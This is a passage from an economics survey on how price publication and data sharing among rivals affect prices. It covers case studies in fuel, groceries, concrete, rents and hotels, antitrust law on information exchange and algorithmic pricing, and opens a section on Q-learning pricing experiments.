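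A national upturn is harder to rule out as a cause of the price rise. The number of unemployed construction workers in Denmark fell by 37 per cent in 1994, and the study has no comparison market outside the country. Its price data also begin only with publication, as Luco (2018) points out in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* If the producers were in a price war in 1993, part of the rise would have happened anyway as prices recovered.

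Luco's own study, of Chilean petrol stations, has a stronger design. In 2012 the government required stations to post their prices on a public website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The rule took effect in Santiago in March and in the other regions in stages until July, apparently for purely technical reasons. Luco could therefore compare cities already on the website with cities not yet on it. He measured margins as the pump price minus the refinery price and taxes, and found that the website raised them by 9 per cent on average.

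The effect depended on how much drivers searched for prices. Luco measured this around each station using the locations of people searching on a smartphone app. Where drivers searched little, margins rose and stations' prices moved closer together, as they would if stations were watching and following one another. Margins rose least, and in some areas fell, where drivers searched a lot. Those areas tended to be richer, so the website did most harm to drivers in poor neighbourhoods.

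Cities with and without the website could be compared for only three months, because the last of the six cities in the data joined in June, three months after the first. The link with searching is also less certain than the average effect, because nobody assigned neighbourhoods to search more or less, and rich areas may differ from poor ones in other ways that affect competition. Luco ruled out several other explanations for the higher margins, including stations with a common owner and changes in how particular brands set prices. In later work with Lemus, he found that some Chilean stations became price leaders after the website opened, and that margins rose in their markets.

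In Perth, Western Australia, this kind of leadership took years to work. Since 2001, petrol stations there have had to report each day's price to the authorities the day before and keep it for 24 hours. The public website FuelWatch shows every price. Stations therefore set prices at the same time, once a day, and then see exactly what the others chose, so few real markets are closer to a repeated game with perfect monitoring.

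Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied 15 years of these prices and found that the leading chain, BP, taught its rivals a weekly pattern. BP raised its prices every Thursday and cut them by about two cents a litre on the days between. Rivals could see the pattern on the website, and BP could check who was following. The market took about three years to settle into this pattern, which softened competition and raised margins. Luco writes that stations needed twelve years from the start of the rule to learn to use it to act as an effective cartel.

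Byrne and de Roos had no second city to compare with Perth. The FuelWatch website had also been running for most of a decade before the pattern took hold, so publication alone cannot have caused it. Publishing prices gave BP a way to act as price leader, but the pattern also depended on BP doing so. An evaluation after two or three years would have missed the higher margins.

### Cheaper groceries in Israel

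Israel requires supermarkets to post online the price of every item they sell in their physical stores. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, compared prices before and after the rule with those in several comparison groups and found that they fell significantly. In the 2019 version, they estimated the fall at 4 to 5 per cent, mainly at premium chains. Chains also began charging the same price in all their stores.

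Ater and Rigbi report that shoppers seldom visited the price-comparison websites that the rule made possible. Journalists, however, used the data to compare what the same goods cost at different chains. Discount chains that did well in these surveys quoted them in advertisements, which made their claims of low prices more believable than a shop's word alone. Shoppers could therefore learn which chain was cheap without looking up prices themselves.

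The same rule might achieve less in a country where newspapers don't report on grocery prices. According to Luco's summary of an earlier version of the paper, price differences between stores narrowed sharply soon after the rule, but the general price level fell only several months later. This delay leaves some doubt about whether the rule caused the fall, because other events had more time to affect prices.

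Italy put up motorway signs that listed the prices of nearby petrol stations. Luco cites research by Rossi and Chintagunta in which margins fell by 20 per cent on average after the signs appeared. Drivers could see the prices just as they were deciding where to stop, without needing an app.

### Germany's live price feed

Six companies sell 84 per cent of the fuel at German petrol stations. They knew one another's prices well even before the government stepped in. In 2011 the Federal Cartel Office, the German competition agency, found that the big oil companies made their stations check local competitors' prices several times a day and report them. Drivers had no comparable source of information, and the agency blamed this for weak competition. Since September 2013, stations have had to send every price change to a central database, which passes it on to phone apps.

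In *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (2023), Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter estimated the feed's effect on prices by comparing German stations with French ones. France had run a similar database since 2007, so it had no such change in 2013. For German prices before the feed, they used 20.5 million reports that drivers had sent to an existing app over the previous year. They gave more weight to the French stations and earlier dates that best matched the German trend. The feed lowered petrol prices by about 2.7 per cent and diesel prices by about 1.8 per cent. The gap between the two fuels was widest in the first five months, after which the effect settled at 1 to 2 per cent for both.

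The difference between the fuels is the most useful part of the study, because the same stations sell both at the same pumps. German diesel drivers cover about twice the distance of petrol drivers, so they had more reason to compare prices before the feed existed. They had also sent the app more price reports. The feed therefore gave petrol drivers more new information.

Montag and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. A share φ of drivers knows all prices and buys from the cheapest station, while the rest pick a station at random and pay up to υ. Fuel costs the stations nothing in the model, so the price equals the margin. If all stations charged the same price, any one could win every informed driver by charging slightly less. Stations therefore vary their prices unpredictably, and each price they use must bring in the same average profit.

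The highest price that stations use is υ. A station that charges υ sells only to its share of the uninformed drivers, so with N stations it earns υ(1 − φ)/N. Every other price they use must earn the same, so the stations together earn υ(1 − φ). Each driver buys one unit, so this is also the average margin that drivers pay. If a feed reaches a random share Δ of drivers, only those who were uninformed learn anything new, and the average margin falls by υΔ(1 − φ).

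Suppose drivers accept a margin of up to 20 cents and the feed reaches a fifth of them.

| Drivers already informed | Average margin before | Average margin after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0 cents | 12.8 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 60% | 8.0 cents | 6.4 cents | 1.6 cents |

The model does not include collusion. It assumes that stations always know one another's prices, so publication changes only what drivers know. This assumption fits Germany, where the oil companies already had the information, but it would not fit the Danish concrete market well.

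The main worry about the estimates is that the early prices came from app users, who may have reported some kinds of station more than others. Montag and colleagues repeated the analysis with official weekly prices, comparing Germany with 26 other EU countries, and reached the same conclusion. In *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) also found an effect from the German feed in data up to 2018, but no notable effect of France's transparency rules on prices.

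In *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, the published version of the study, Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) name three conditions that help publication lower prices: customers know little about prices beforehand, there are many sellers, and information campaigns support the price feed. The 2023 version found that prices fell when local radio stations began announcing the cheapest fuel in their area.

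### When software reads the feed

The database that helped drivers also gave German stations a continuous, machine-readable record of their rivals' prices. Pricing software that could use such data became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

The researchers first had to work out which stations used the software, because no public list exists. They looked for sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its price, and counted the station as an adopter when several measures shifted at about the same time. Most of the shifts came around the time the software became widely available. In an early draft, they estimated that about 30 per cent of stations had such a shift.

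Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a manager might buy it just when local conditions were changing. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions made at the brand's headquarters. When a chain adopts software across its network, a station is more likely to get it regardless of local conditions.

A station with no competitor nearby earned no more after adopting. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In the 2020 version, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets did not change where one station adopted and rose 28 per cent where both did.

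The results from stations without competitors rule out an explanation that doesn't involve collusion, which is that the software got better at finding the highest price drivers would pay. That would have raised margins at those stations too. The result for two-station markets fits the condition in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, under which one inattentive seller can undo collusion. When only one station has software, it can respond quickly to its rival's price cuts, but it can still undercut a rival whose manager is slow to notice.

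Higher margins do not show how the programs achieved them. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may follow rules that match a rival's price, which makes undercutting pointless. Clark and Ershov (2023), a shorter article with the same title, also discusses the possibility that the software supplier coordinates the stations that use its product. Because the study inferred adoption from behaviour, it will have put some stations in the wrong group, which usually makes a real effect look smaller.

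The 2013 and 2017 results are compatible. The 2013 result measures what happened when drivers gained information while human managers set most prices. The 2017 result compares stations with and without software when all of them had the same public feed, so it cannot show what the software would have done without the feed. Stations had already checked rivals' prices by hand, so the feed may have mainly changed how quickly they got those prices and in what format.

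### One price rise a day

By early 2026, German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day. Prices jumped and then drifted down seven or eight times a day, so a driver who checked an app could find a different price on arrival. From 1 April 2026, after the war with Iran pushed up oil prices, Germany allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. They could still cut them at any time, and the live feed continued as before.

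*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins, defined as the price without taxes minus the wholesale price, at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before the rule and the two weeks after. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The estimates for diesel, between 2.3 and 3.1 cents, are too imprecise to rule out either no rise or one as large as petrol's. Margins at the big brands rose by about a cent less than at small and independent stations.

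Two explanations seem plausible. First, a station that cannot raise its price until the next noon may set it high as insurance against rising costs. Second, the rule makes starting a price war more expensive. Under the old pattern, a station that started one could be back at a high price within hours. Now that station and any rival that matches its cut are stuck with the lower price until the next noon. The second explanation means a larger D in the formula T / (T + D).

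The evidence for any effect is still thin. The rule applied to every German station at once, so Jung and colleagues had no comparison group and had to assume that margins would have continued on their earlier path without it. That is a strong assumption a month into an oil crisis, when wholesale prices were swinging. The effect was largest right after the rule began and then faded, and the data end on 15 April. Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and studies there have found no clear effect on average prices.

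Not every driver lost. Prices were now lowest from about seven in the morning until noon, which made it easier to plan a cheap fill-up. The estimates average posted prices without weighting them by litres sold, so they would overstate the harm if many drivers switched to the morning.

### Britain's Fuel Finder

Britain began its own test in 2026 with Fuel Finder, a compulsory public feed of fuel prices. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had recommended such a feed in 2023, after concluding that competition between petrol stations was not working well. It found that supermarkets' average fuel margins had risen by 6 pence a litre between 2019 and 2022, and that drivers could save up to £4.50 on filling a typical family car by choosing the cheapest station no more than five minutes away.

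Since 2 February 2026, every petrol station has had to report a price change within 30 minutes, and the company that runs the database must then update it within five (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Fuel Finder*, 2026). A new price can therefore take up to about 35 minutes to reach an app (Rijo, *Explaining Fuel Finder*, 2026). There is no official app, but the government gives the data free to any service that wants it. Google Maps and Waze have shown the prices since 8 October.

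Drivers and rivals can read the feed equally easily, so a station that cuts its price in the morning can expect rivals to respond by midday. A station also wants drivers to know about a cut at once, but it gains if the apps keep showing its old price for a while after a rise, since drivers may turn up expecting to pay less. Late reports are therefore more likely to hide price rises than cuts, which is bad for drivers and useful to rivals watching for cuts.

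CMA (2026) estimates that 97 per cent of stations have registered and that they sell 99 per cent of the country's road fuel. The accuracy of their prices is more disputed. In July, Jervis's *Fuel Finder fail* reported an analysis suggesting that hundreds of stations were breaking the rules, and What Car?'s *£2m scheme to save motorists’ money is an IT fiasco* complained of wrong and outdated prices. The CMA replies that an old price is not proof of a breach. The database rejects a report identical to the one it already holds, so the time shown is that of the last change, and a small rural station may keep one price for days. By August the CMA had sent 1,166 letters and issued compliance notices for 53 sites, mostly to make stations register. It had fined nobody, and the company running the database had not referred any suspected cases of late price reporting.

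Nobody can yet say how the scheme has affected prices. Retailers' average margin was 11.2 pence a litre in June, slightly above the 2025 average of 10.7 pence. Margins were already high in 2025, with supermarkets averaging 8.4 per cent on fuel in the first half of the year, against 4 per cent in 2017 (CMA, 2025). The CMA's main concern is what it calls passive pricing, in which retailers are slow to adjust prices when costs change and do not cut them to win customers. One retailer's margin rose by 4 pence in June because its costs fell before it adjusted its prices. The same delay had reduced its margin in March, when costs were rising. Passive pricing may be tacit collusion or just inertia, and it is impossible to tell which from prices alone.

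The timing makes the scheme difficult to evaluate. Stations had been reporting for less than four weeks when the war with Iran began on 28 February. Petrol then rose by 20 pence a litre in March. It fell by 16 pence in November, the largest monthly drop since the RAC, a motoring organisation, began its records in 2000 (Young, 2026, *Petrol prices fall 16p in November in biggest monthly drop on record*). In its 2024 consultation on the scheme, the government expected savings of about 3 pence a litre. A simple comparison of prices before and after cannot detect an effect of that size among such swings.

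Good comparison groups are scarce. Every part of the United Kingdom joined at the same time, and Germany, an obvious foreign comparison, changed its own rules on 1 April. Comparing prices before and after the scheme began is also difficult, because twelve large retailers had been publishing theirs voluntarily since 2023 or early 2024. Researchers may do better with Luco's method, comparing areas where drivers look up prices often with areas where they rarely do. The arrival of the data on Google Maps in October should have increased the number who look. The CMA planned to publish a fuller assessment of retailers' pricing, including the scheme's effect, in autumn 2026.

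Drivers can gain from shopping around even if the scheme leaves average prices unchanged. In June the CMA put the possible saving at up to £9 a tank, twice its 2023 figure. But this saving depends on stations charging different prices, and in Chile prices drew closer together in the areas where drivers searched least.

### Who learned something new

The direction of the effect seems to depend on who learned more from publication.

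| Market | What customers gained | What rivals gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete, 1993 | Other builders' prices, to use in bargaining | Discounts that had been secret | Prices up 15–20% in a year |
| Chilean petrol, 2012 | Live prices, which drivers used in some areas much more than in others | Live prices | Margins up 9% on average, least where drivers searched most |
| Perth petrol, 2001 | The next day's prices | The next day's prices | Margins up after about a decade |
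| Israeli supermarkets | Press surveys and credible advertisements | Prices of all items | Prices down 4–5% |
| German petrol, 2013 | Live prices on their phones | Little, since they already checked one another | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8% |

Luco's 9 per cent is a change in margins, while the German 2.7 per cent is a change in the pump price, which is mostly tax and the cost of fuel. As a rough guide to scale using British figures, a 9 per cent rise in a margin of 10.7 pence adds about 1 pence a litre. A 2.7 per cent fall in the pre-war petrol price of 132.83 pence takes off 3.6 pence, or a third of that margin. Germany's drivers probably gained more per litre than Chile's lost, although the Chilean rise is somewhat larger than this estimate because Luco's margins also include distribution costs.

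Publication lowered prices where customers had known little and the new information reached them, and raised prices where rivals used the information more than customers did. Most of the support for this pattern comes from interpreting the cases afterwards, and the few markets studied differ in so many ways that other explanations could also fit. Two studies test it more directly. Luco compares neighbourhoods under the same rule, and Montag and colleagues compare two fuels at the same pumps. Both find that the effect of publication varied as expected with what drivers knew or tried to find out.

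Perth fits less well. Drivers there do shop around, both between stations and between days, according to research by Byrne and de Roos that Luco cites, yet margins still rose. A regular weekly price pattern may explain this. Drivers who know that prices jump on Thursday can fill up on Wednesday, but that does not make the Thursday jump any riskier for a station that expects its rivals to raise prices too. Waiting for the cheap day rewards all stations equally, so it does not give any one of them a reason to undercut the others.

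Most evaluations also cover only the first year or two. The German effect shrank within months, and the software that raised margins spread four years after the feed began. Perth's stations took longer still. Early figures from any price feed, including Britain's, are therefore a better guide to how quickly customers respond than to what sellers will eventually learn to do with it.

Governments can also choose which prices to publish. Austria shows drivers only the cheaper half of local stations, which gives stations an extra reason to keep their prices low enough to be listed. The German feed shows every station. Bernhardt and colleagues found that Austria's first fuel-price rule, in 2011, initially lowered the price of ordinary petrol, but that later transparency measures cancelled that reduction and eventually raised the price. Rivals may have learned enough about each other's prices from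 even a partial list, or they may have kept reading each other's roadside price boards.

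## Private data sharing between rivals: market studies and court cases

A private data service, unlike a public price feed, can inform only the sellers, which makes collusion easier in Schultz's model. Melbourne's five big petrol chains, BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven, all subscribed to a service run by a data company called Informed Sources. Every 15 or 30 minutes, each chain sent the company the price at every one of its stations, and in return it could see the other chains' prices. Between them, the five chains set prices at more than two thirds of Australia's petrol stations. Drivers could get the company's prices only twice a day and for limited areas, according to a case study by Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication*.

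In August 2014 Australia's competition agency, the ACCC, took Informed Sources and the five chains to court. It alleged that a chain could use the service to propose a price rise, watch how the others responded, withdraw the rise if too few followed, and punish those that did not follow. The parties settled in December 2015. Coles agreed to leave the service when its contract ended in April 2016. Informed Sources agreed to offer the same data free to consumers and on reasonable commercial terms to others, such as app developers.

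The ACCC expected both changes to strengthen competition, and the economics of the time supported that view. But no app developer took up the data. Informed Sources also sent all its price spotters, who drove around recording prices, to Coles's stations. They covered 75 stations a day from the day Coles stopped sending its prices, and 98 a day from June. The other four chains could therefore still see most of Coles's prices daily, while Coles could no longer see theirs in nearly as much detail as before.

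### What happened after Coles left

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition softened and margins rose. The detailed figures here come from their 2023 working paper, which used daily prices from Melbourne stations between May 2015 and December 2017. Petrol prices there move in cycles, drifting down towards the wholesale cost over about a month before all the chains raise them sharply within a few days. After Coles left, prices fell more slowly and stopped falling at a higher level.

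| | Coles | The four chains still on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average margin, Australian cents a litre | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Margin at the bottom of the cycle, before and after | 0, then 5.5 | 0, then 1.8 |
| Price cuts per station in the first tenth of a cycle | 1.7, then 0.5 | No change |
| Melbourne drivers who named it as their usual retailer | 44%, then 30% | 49%, then 57% |
| Estimated change in daily profit | Up 4% | Up 38% to 77% |

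Margins rose by roughly 50 per cent, and Byrne and colleagues estimate that the settlement raised the chains' profits by 33 million Australian dollars a year.

The study compares the same stations before and after Coles left the service, without a control city. Sydney's prices changed in the same way, but Coles had left the service there too. Coles's prices also diverged from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended. Byrne and colleagues suggest that it may have lost access to the data early, and they leave March and April out of the estimates. The evidence for a causal effect is still good. There were no mergers or large cost shocks at the time, the change lasted until two of the chains changed owners or partners in 2019, and only Coles began changing its prices less often. The market share and profit figures are less reliable, because the shares come from surveys of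 180 and 165 Melbourne drivers and the profits depend on a model of where drivers buy. The ACCC had retained two of the five researchers for the case, and 7-Eleven had retained another.

### How not seeing a rival's price can raise prices

Byrne and colleagues explain the result with a model of two petrol stations at opposite ends of a road. Drivers live evenly spaced between them and weigh a lower price against a longer trip. If travel costs are such that both stations earn a margin of 8 cents when they set their prices at the same time, a station's most profitable margin is halfway between its rival's margin and 8 cents.

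If one station tries a margin of 12 cents, the other does best at 10. If the first station can see that price, it does best at 9. The other then moves to 8.5, and before long both are back near 8. But if the first station cannot see its rival's price, and the rival knows this, the first station stays at 12 and the rival has no reason to go below 10.

| | Margin | Share of customers | Profit per litre sold in the whole market |
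|---|---|---|---|
| Each station, if both set prices at once | 8 cents | 50% | 4 cents |
| Station that cannot see its rival | 12 cents | 37.5% | 4.5 cents |
| Station that can | 10 cents | 62.5% | 6.25 cents |

The station that cannot see its rival's prices loses a quarter of its customers but still earns slightly more, while its rival earns much more. Coles and the other chains had similar results.

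In this model, neither station threatens a price war or needs to care about the future. Byrne and colleagues add that models of collusion with repeated play make the same predictions, so the price data do not show whether the Melbourne chains were colluding more after 2016 or only competing less. Coles had become the kind of inattentive seller that, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, can undo collusion. Its rivals undercut it and took many of its customers, but their margins were higher than before.

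If leaving the service was profitable, no chain left earlier perhaps because each preferred to wait for a rival to leave first. In the example, a station gains half a cent by giving up its view of the other, but 2.25 cents if the other gives up its view first.

### Removing one member or two

The chains also had to agree, without talking, on when to raise prices and end each cycle. All of them earn more once everyone has raised prices, but the first to do so loses customers until the rest follow. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*. The payoffs below, for two chains, are an illustration that fits their assumptions.

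| Daily profit of one chain | The other has not raised its price | The other has raised its price |
|---|---|---|
| It has not raised its price | 2 | 5 |
| It has raised its price | 0 | 6 |

When every chain sees the others' prices, the last one to hold out gains by raising its price, because it then earns 6 a day instead of 5. The first chain to raise its price can therefore count on the others to follow. It earns nothing for a few hours and 6 a day afterwards, so no chain waits long. Hiding the others' prices from one chain does not stop this. The others can still see its price, so it can go first.

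The model therefore predicts that price rises would be just as quick after Coles left the service and that Coles would start leading them. Price rises took 5.57 days on average before Coles left and 5.60 days after. Coles had the largest share of early-moving stations in 1 of 11 price rises while it was on the service, and in 9 of 16 after it left.

If two chains cannot see each other's prices, the first to raise its price may wait a long time for the other to follow. Suppose each chain earns 6 if both raise and 2 if both hold, and if only one raises, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. If each thinks the other is equally likely to raise or hold, raising earns an average of 3 and holding earns 3.5, so both hold and prices stay low. If a chain that raised alone earned 1.5 instead of 0, raising would average 3.75 and both would raise. In general, the chains hold when a chain loses more by raising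 alone (here 2 − 0) than by failing to join the other's rise (here 6 − 5). Adding chains that can see every price does not change this, because they wait for both of the original chains to raise.

Byrne and colleagues conclude that the ACCC might have done better to remove two chains, and that this remedy would work best where customers switch quickly, because a chain that raises its prices first would then lose more sales. No regulator has tried it. The prediction also depends on how chains deal with uncertainty, because raising prices together is still an equilibrium if each chain is confident that the other will do so. Price apps for drivers would increase the sales lost by raising prices first, but they would also let the two chains see each other's prices again. The paper suggests publishing advice on where and when to buy instead of raw prices.

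### Bargaining through prices

Economists since Stigler have mostly treated information about rivals as a way to detect cheating. Petrol chains in Melbourne also used it to negotiate. Byrne (2026), in *Negotiating Coordination*, describes a five-year transition in which the chains made and refused offers through prices alone. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a talk he gave about the study and covers the details for 2007 to 2013.

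At first, all the chains raised their prices every Wednesday. Coles and BP went first. Smaller rivals, particularly Woolworths, followed some hours later, gaining customers in the meantime. Byrne interprets this delay as a reward for joining the rise. When a smaller chain waited too long, the leader let the cycle collapse, and once priced below wholesale cost for four straight weeks. The day of the price rise drifted from Wednesday to Monday during 18 months of instability, when drivers could find large price differences between stations.

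The leaders eventually switched to raising prices at a handful of stations, waiting for competitors to match, and then raising the rest over several days. Margins at the bottom of the cycle stayed near zero, so a chain gained little by holding out. By the end, margins across the market were about 30 per cent higher than at the start. Price wars in Green and Porter's model only deter cheating, but Byrne thinks that rivals in Melbourne also learned from them that their latest demands were too high.

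The 2023 case study by Byrne and colleagues shows the newer method hour by hour. It uses Sydney prices from April 2017, because Melbourne's hourly data were confidential. On 4 April, Woolworths raised the price at three stations to 137.9 cents, and Caltex did the same at one. The next day Caltex tried 133.9 cents at one station for three hours. On 6 April BP moved 16 stations to 137.9 and one to 139.9. Woolworths and Caltex followed at 139.9 within two hours, and hundreds of stations ended up at that price. Five of the six stations that signalled before the rise were in outlying suburbs, where a brief high price loses few sales. Without a service that showed every station's prices, rivals might have taken hours to notice the signals.

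The Sydney data came from a government feed that drivers could also read. So opening the data to consumers, as the Melbourne settlement did, would probably not have stopped the signalling even if developers had built the apps, because hardly any driver has a reason to study a three-hour price rise at a distant station.

Byrne compares this with Quebec, where petrol retailers who fixed prices by telephone made up to 65 calls in a day to coordinate one increase. Melbourne's chains learned to coordinate without calls, though it took them years of mistakes. Staff set the prices in Melbourne, and pricing programs might reach such an arrangement faster or slower.

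### Airlines, landlords and casino-hotels

By the early 1990s, US airlines had found a cheaper way to signal price rises. They published fares through a shared computer database, and each fare could carry a date on which ticket sales would begin. An airline could post a higher fare that would start in two weeks, see whether the others posted it too, and withdraw it before selling any tickets at that price. In terms of the petrol example, the leader's payoff was 2 instead of 0, because proposing a rise cost nothing. The US Justice Department sued in 1992. The settlement limited the airlines' ability to announce fares on individual routes before customers could buy them, as Byrne and colleagues note. This made it harder to propose price rises, but airlines could still police them by watching one another's current fares.

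RealPage's software goes further, because landlords send it their rents and occupancy and it recommends a price for each flat. The government's 2024 complaint alleged that landlords who would otherwise compete were sharing confidential data this way to align their rents. The recommendations are not binding, but Byrne points to research linking the software to rents higher than competition would explain.

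In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement, subject to court approval. It would bar the software from using rivals' non-public data when it calculates a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts. The age limit alone would be a weak safeguard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, a defection that stays hidden for 12 rounds raises the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation only to 0.94, which a patient landlord who sets rents monthly would easily meet. The limits on live use and local detail probably matter more, because they hide which landlord cut its rent. Landlords can still read the rents their rivals advertise.

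Hotel guests brought a similar claim against several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, which supplies pricing software called Rainmaker. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated it on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*. At this stage judges must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. According to the complaint, each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private room prices and occupancy, and the software combined these with competitors' figures to recommend a rate several times a day. The plaintiffs also allege that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90 per cent of the time, that staff needed special permission to override one, and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did.

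The plaintiffs call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Cendyn as the hub and each hotel's contract with it as a spoke. The arrangement is a price-fixing cartel only if the hotels also had an agreement with one another, which lawyers call the rim. The lower court found no rim because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, they kept the final say over their prices, and the complaint did not show that Cendyn pooled their data.

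The appeals court disagreed on each point. The alleged conspiracy was the hotels' joint use of the software from 2018, regardless of when each hotel first bought it. Firms can fix prices without always keeping to them, and 90 per cent adherence is close to always. Plaintiffs cannot know how secret software treats the data until the defendants have to disclose it. The complaint also alleged that every hotel knew its rivals were supplying the same kind of data. No hotel had to see its rivals' figures, because each would benefit from them through its recommended rate. The intermediary in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model helps its clients in a similar way.

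The judges gave most weight to how odd the prices looked for casinos. In 2017 gambling brought in about 72 per cent of the industry's revenue and rooms only 11 per cent, so a casino with empty rooms has a strong reason to cut its rates and fill them with gamblers. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more. The judges could think of no explanation other than collusion. Inflation explains part of the later rise, since American consumer prices went up by about 14 per cent over the same three years, but the figures for 2017 to 2019 are harder to explain that way.

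The Third Circuit's Atlantic City ruling is the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Las Vegas hotels that used Cendyn's software, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. The district court had found no plausible claim that confidential data passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm. The Atlantic City ruling does not settle how Rainmaker works or whether anyone broke the law, and Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) stresses that sharing a pricing tool is not automatically unlawful.

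### Where the law draws the line

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two sellers that each decide alone to match the other's price have not made such an agreement, so parallel prices alone are not enough to prove a violation. A plaintiff also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a common plan. The Third Circuit has said that the first two factors may prove little when a few firms dominate a market, since those firms may avoid undercutting one another simply because they expect their rivals to respond.

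Exchanging information with rivals is not illegal in itself under American law. Courts consider the structure of the industry and the kind of data, and treat exchanges of current prices as the most dangerous. The age and detail of the data matter because recent, detailed data are more useful to a cartel. From the 1990s until 2023, the government normally considered surveys of health care prices and wages safe if an independent party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined at least five providers, none with more than a quarter of the weight. The Justice Department then withdrew this guidance, partly because modern software can extract useful information from old or pooled data.

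European law covers concerted practices as well as agreements. In its 2011 guidelines, the European Commission treated an exchange of future prices between competitors as a restriction "by object", which it can prohibit without proving any effect on the market. One example in the guidelines, close to the Melbourne case, involves four companies that own all the petrol stations in a country. They phone one another with their current prices and argue that these are public because every station displays them. The Commission did not consider the information genuinely public, since anyone else would have to travel all over the country to collect it. Its 2023 guidelines also cover indirect exchanges, including those that run through a shared algorithm. European courts allow a company to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, as long as the companies have no direct or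 indirect contact that replaces the risks of competition with cooperation.

| | Safer | Riskier | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Customers can get the data as easily as rivals | Only subscribing sellers see them | Rivals can respond to a price cut that customers miss |
| Age | Past periods | Current or future prices | Current prices allow quick punishment, and future prices allow proposals |
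| Detail | Totals for many firms | Each firm's own figures | Individual figures show who cut its price |
| Conduct | Each firm reacts to prices it can see | Firms knowingly rely on one another's private data or follow a common plan | A common plan settles which price to aim for |

These tests fit the kind of cartel Stigler described, which has to find out who is cutting prices. They fit less well where a cartel divides the market, as the graphite producers did when they chose to share only totals. The difficulty in Melbourne is different, because limiting what one chain could see raised prices.

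### Extending liability to tacit collusion

Atlantic City's hotels allegedly shared private data through one supplier, so a court can look for an agreement among them. If two shops' programs read only each other's public web pages and both learn to keep prices high, customers pay just as much as they would under an agreement, but there may be no agreement for a court to find.

Some lawyers want courts to focus on that harm. Mealey's reported in *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (2025) that outside groups in the Atlantic City appeal warned that AI would let cartels escape the law unless judges looked at the effect on prices instead of whether people had dealt with one another. Byrne's study supports part of this argument. He says lawmakers assumed firms would coordinate in ordinary language, whereas Melbourne's chains did it with prices. A narrower bill, introduced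 in the US Senate in 2024, would presume an agreement whenever companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. This would help plaintiffs like the hotel guests but would not reach the two shops.

In objecting to the case against Rainmaker, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formula would be breaking the law. The judges replied that a spreadsheet does not collect rivals' private data and return them as a recommended price. If the allegations are true, that answers the objection for Rainmaker, but it would not answer it for sellers that had merely bought the same program and fed it public prices. The opinion also cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better software can work against collusion, because more accurate demand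 forecasts make undercutting more tempting when customers are willing to pay high prices.

Collusion is also difficult to prove. An Australian Senate inquiry into petrol prices concluded that uniform prices were not evidence of collusion. If high prices alone were enough for liability, sellers with high costs or little competition could be liable too.

Even with proof, a court would need a workable order. Byrne and colleagues point out that it is difficult to forbid a firm from changing its own prices. Ordering a seller to ignore its rivals' prices would put it in Coles's position, and if the rivals knew about the order, prices could rise.

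Regulators could instead ban moves that are useful only to rivals, as the airline settlement did with fares that nobody could yet buy. Requiring petrol stations to keep a new price for a full day would similarly make a three-hour signal in a distant suburb expensive. But Perth's stations settled on a shared weekly price pattern under such a rule. Byrne thinks the rule helped them do so sooner than Melbourne's stations did, because they could not bargain over a few hours' delay.

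## Experiments with pricing algorithms, and tests that use their records

Market data rarely show whether programs can learn to keep prices high just by reading each other's public prices. Margins rose at German petrol stations where all local rivals had pricing software, but posted prices do not show what the software had learned. In a simulated market, researchers can read a program's whole strategy, force it to cut its price, or hide its rival's prices from it.

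### How Q-learning sellers learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two identical sellers with a unit cost of 1. In a single round of competition each would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Each seller used a Q-learning program to choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The discount factor was 0.95. Nobody told the programs how demand worked or suggested that they cooperate.

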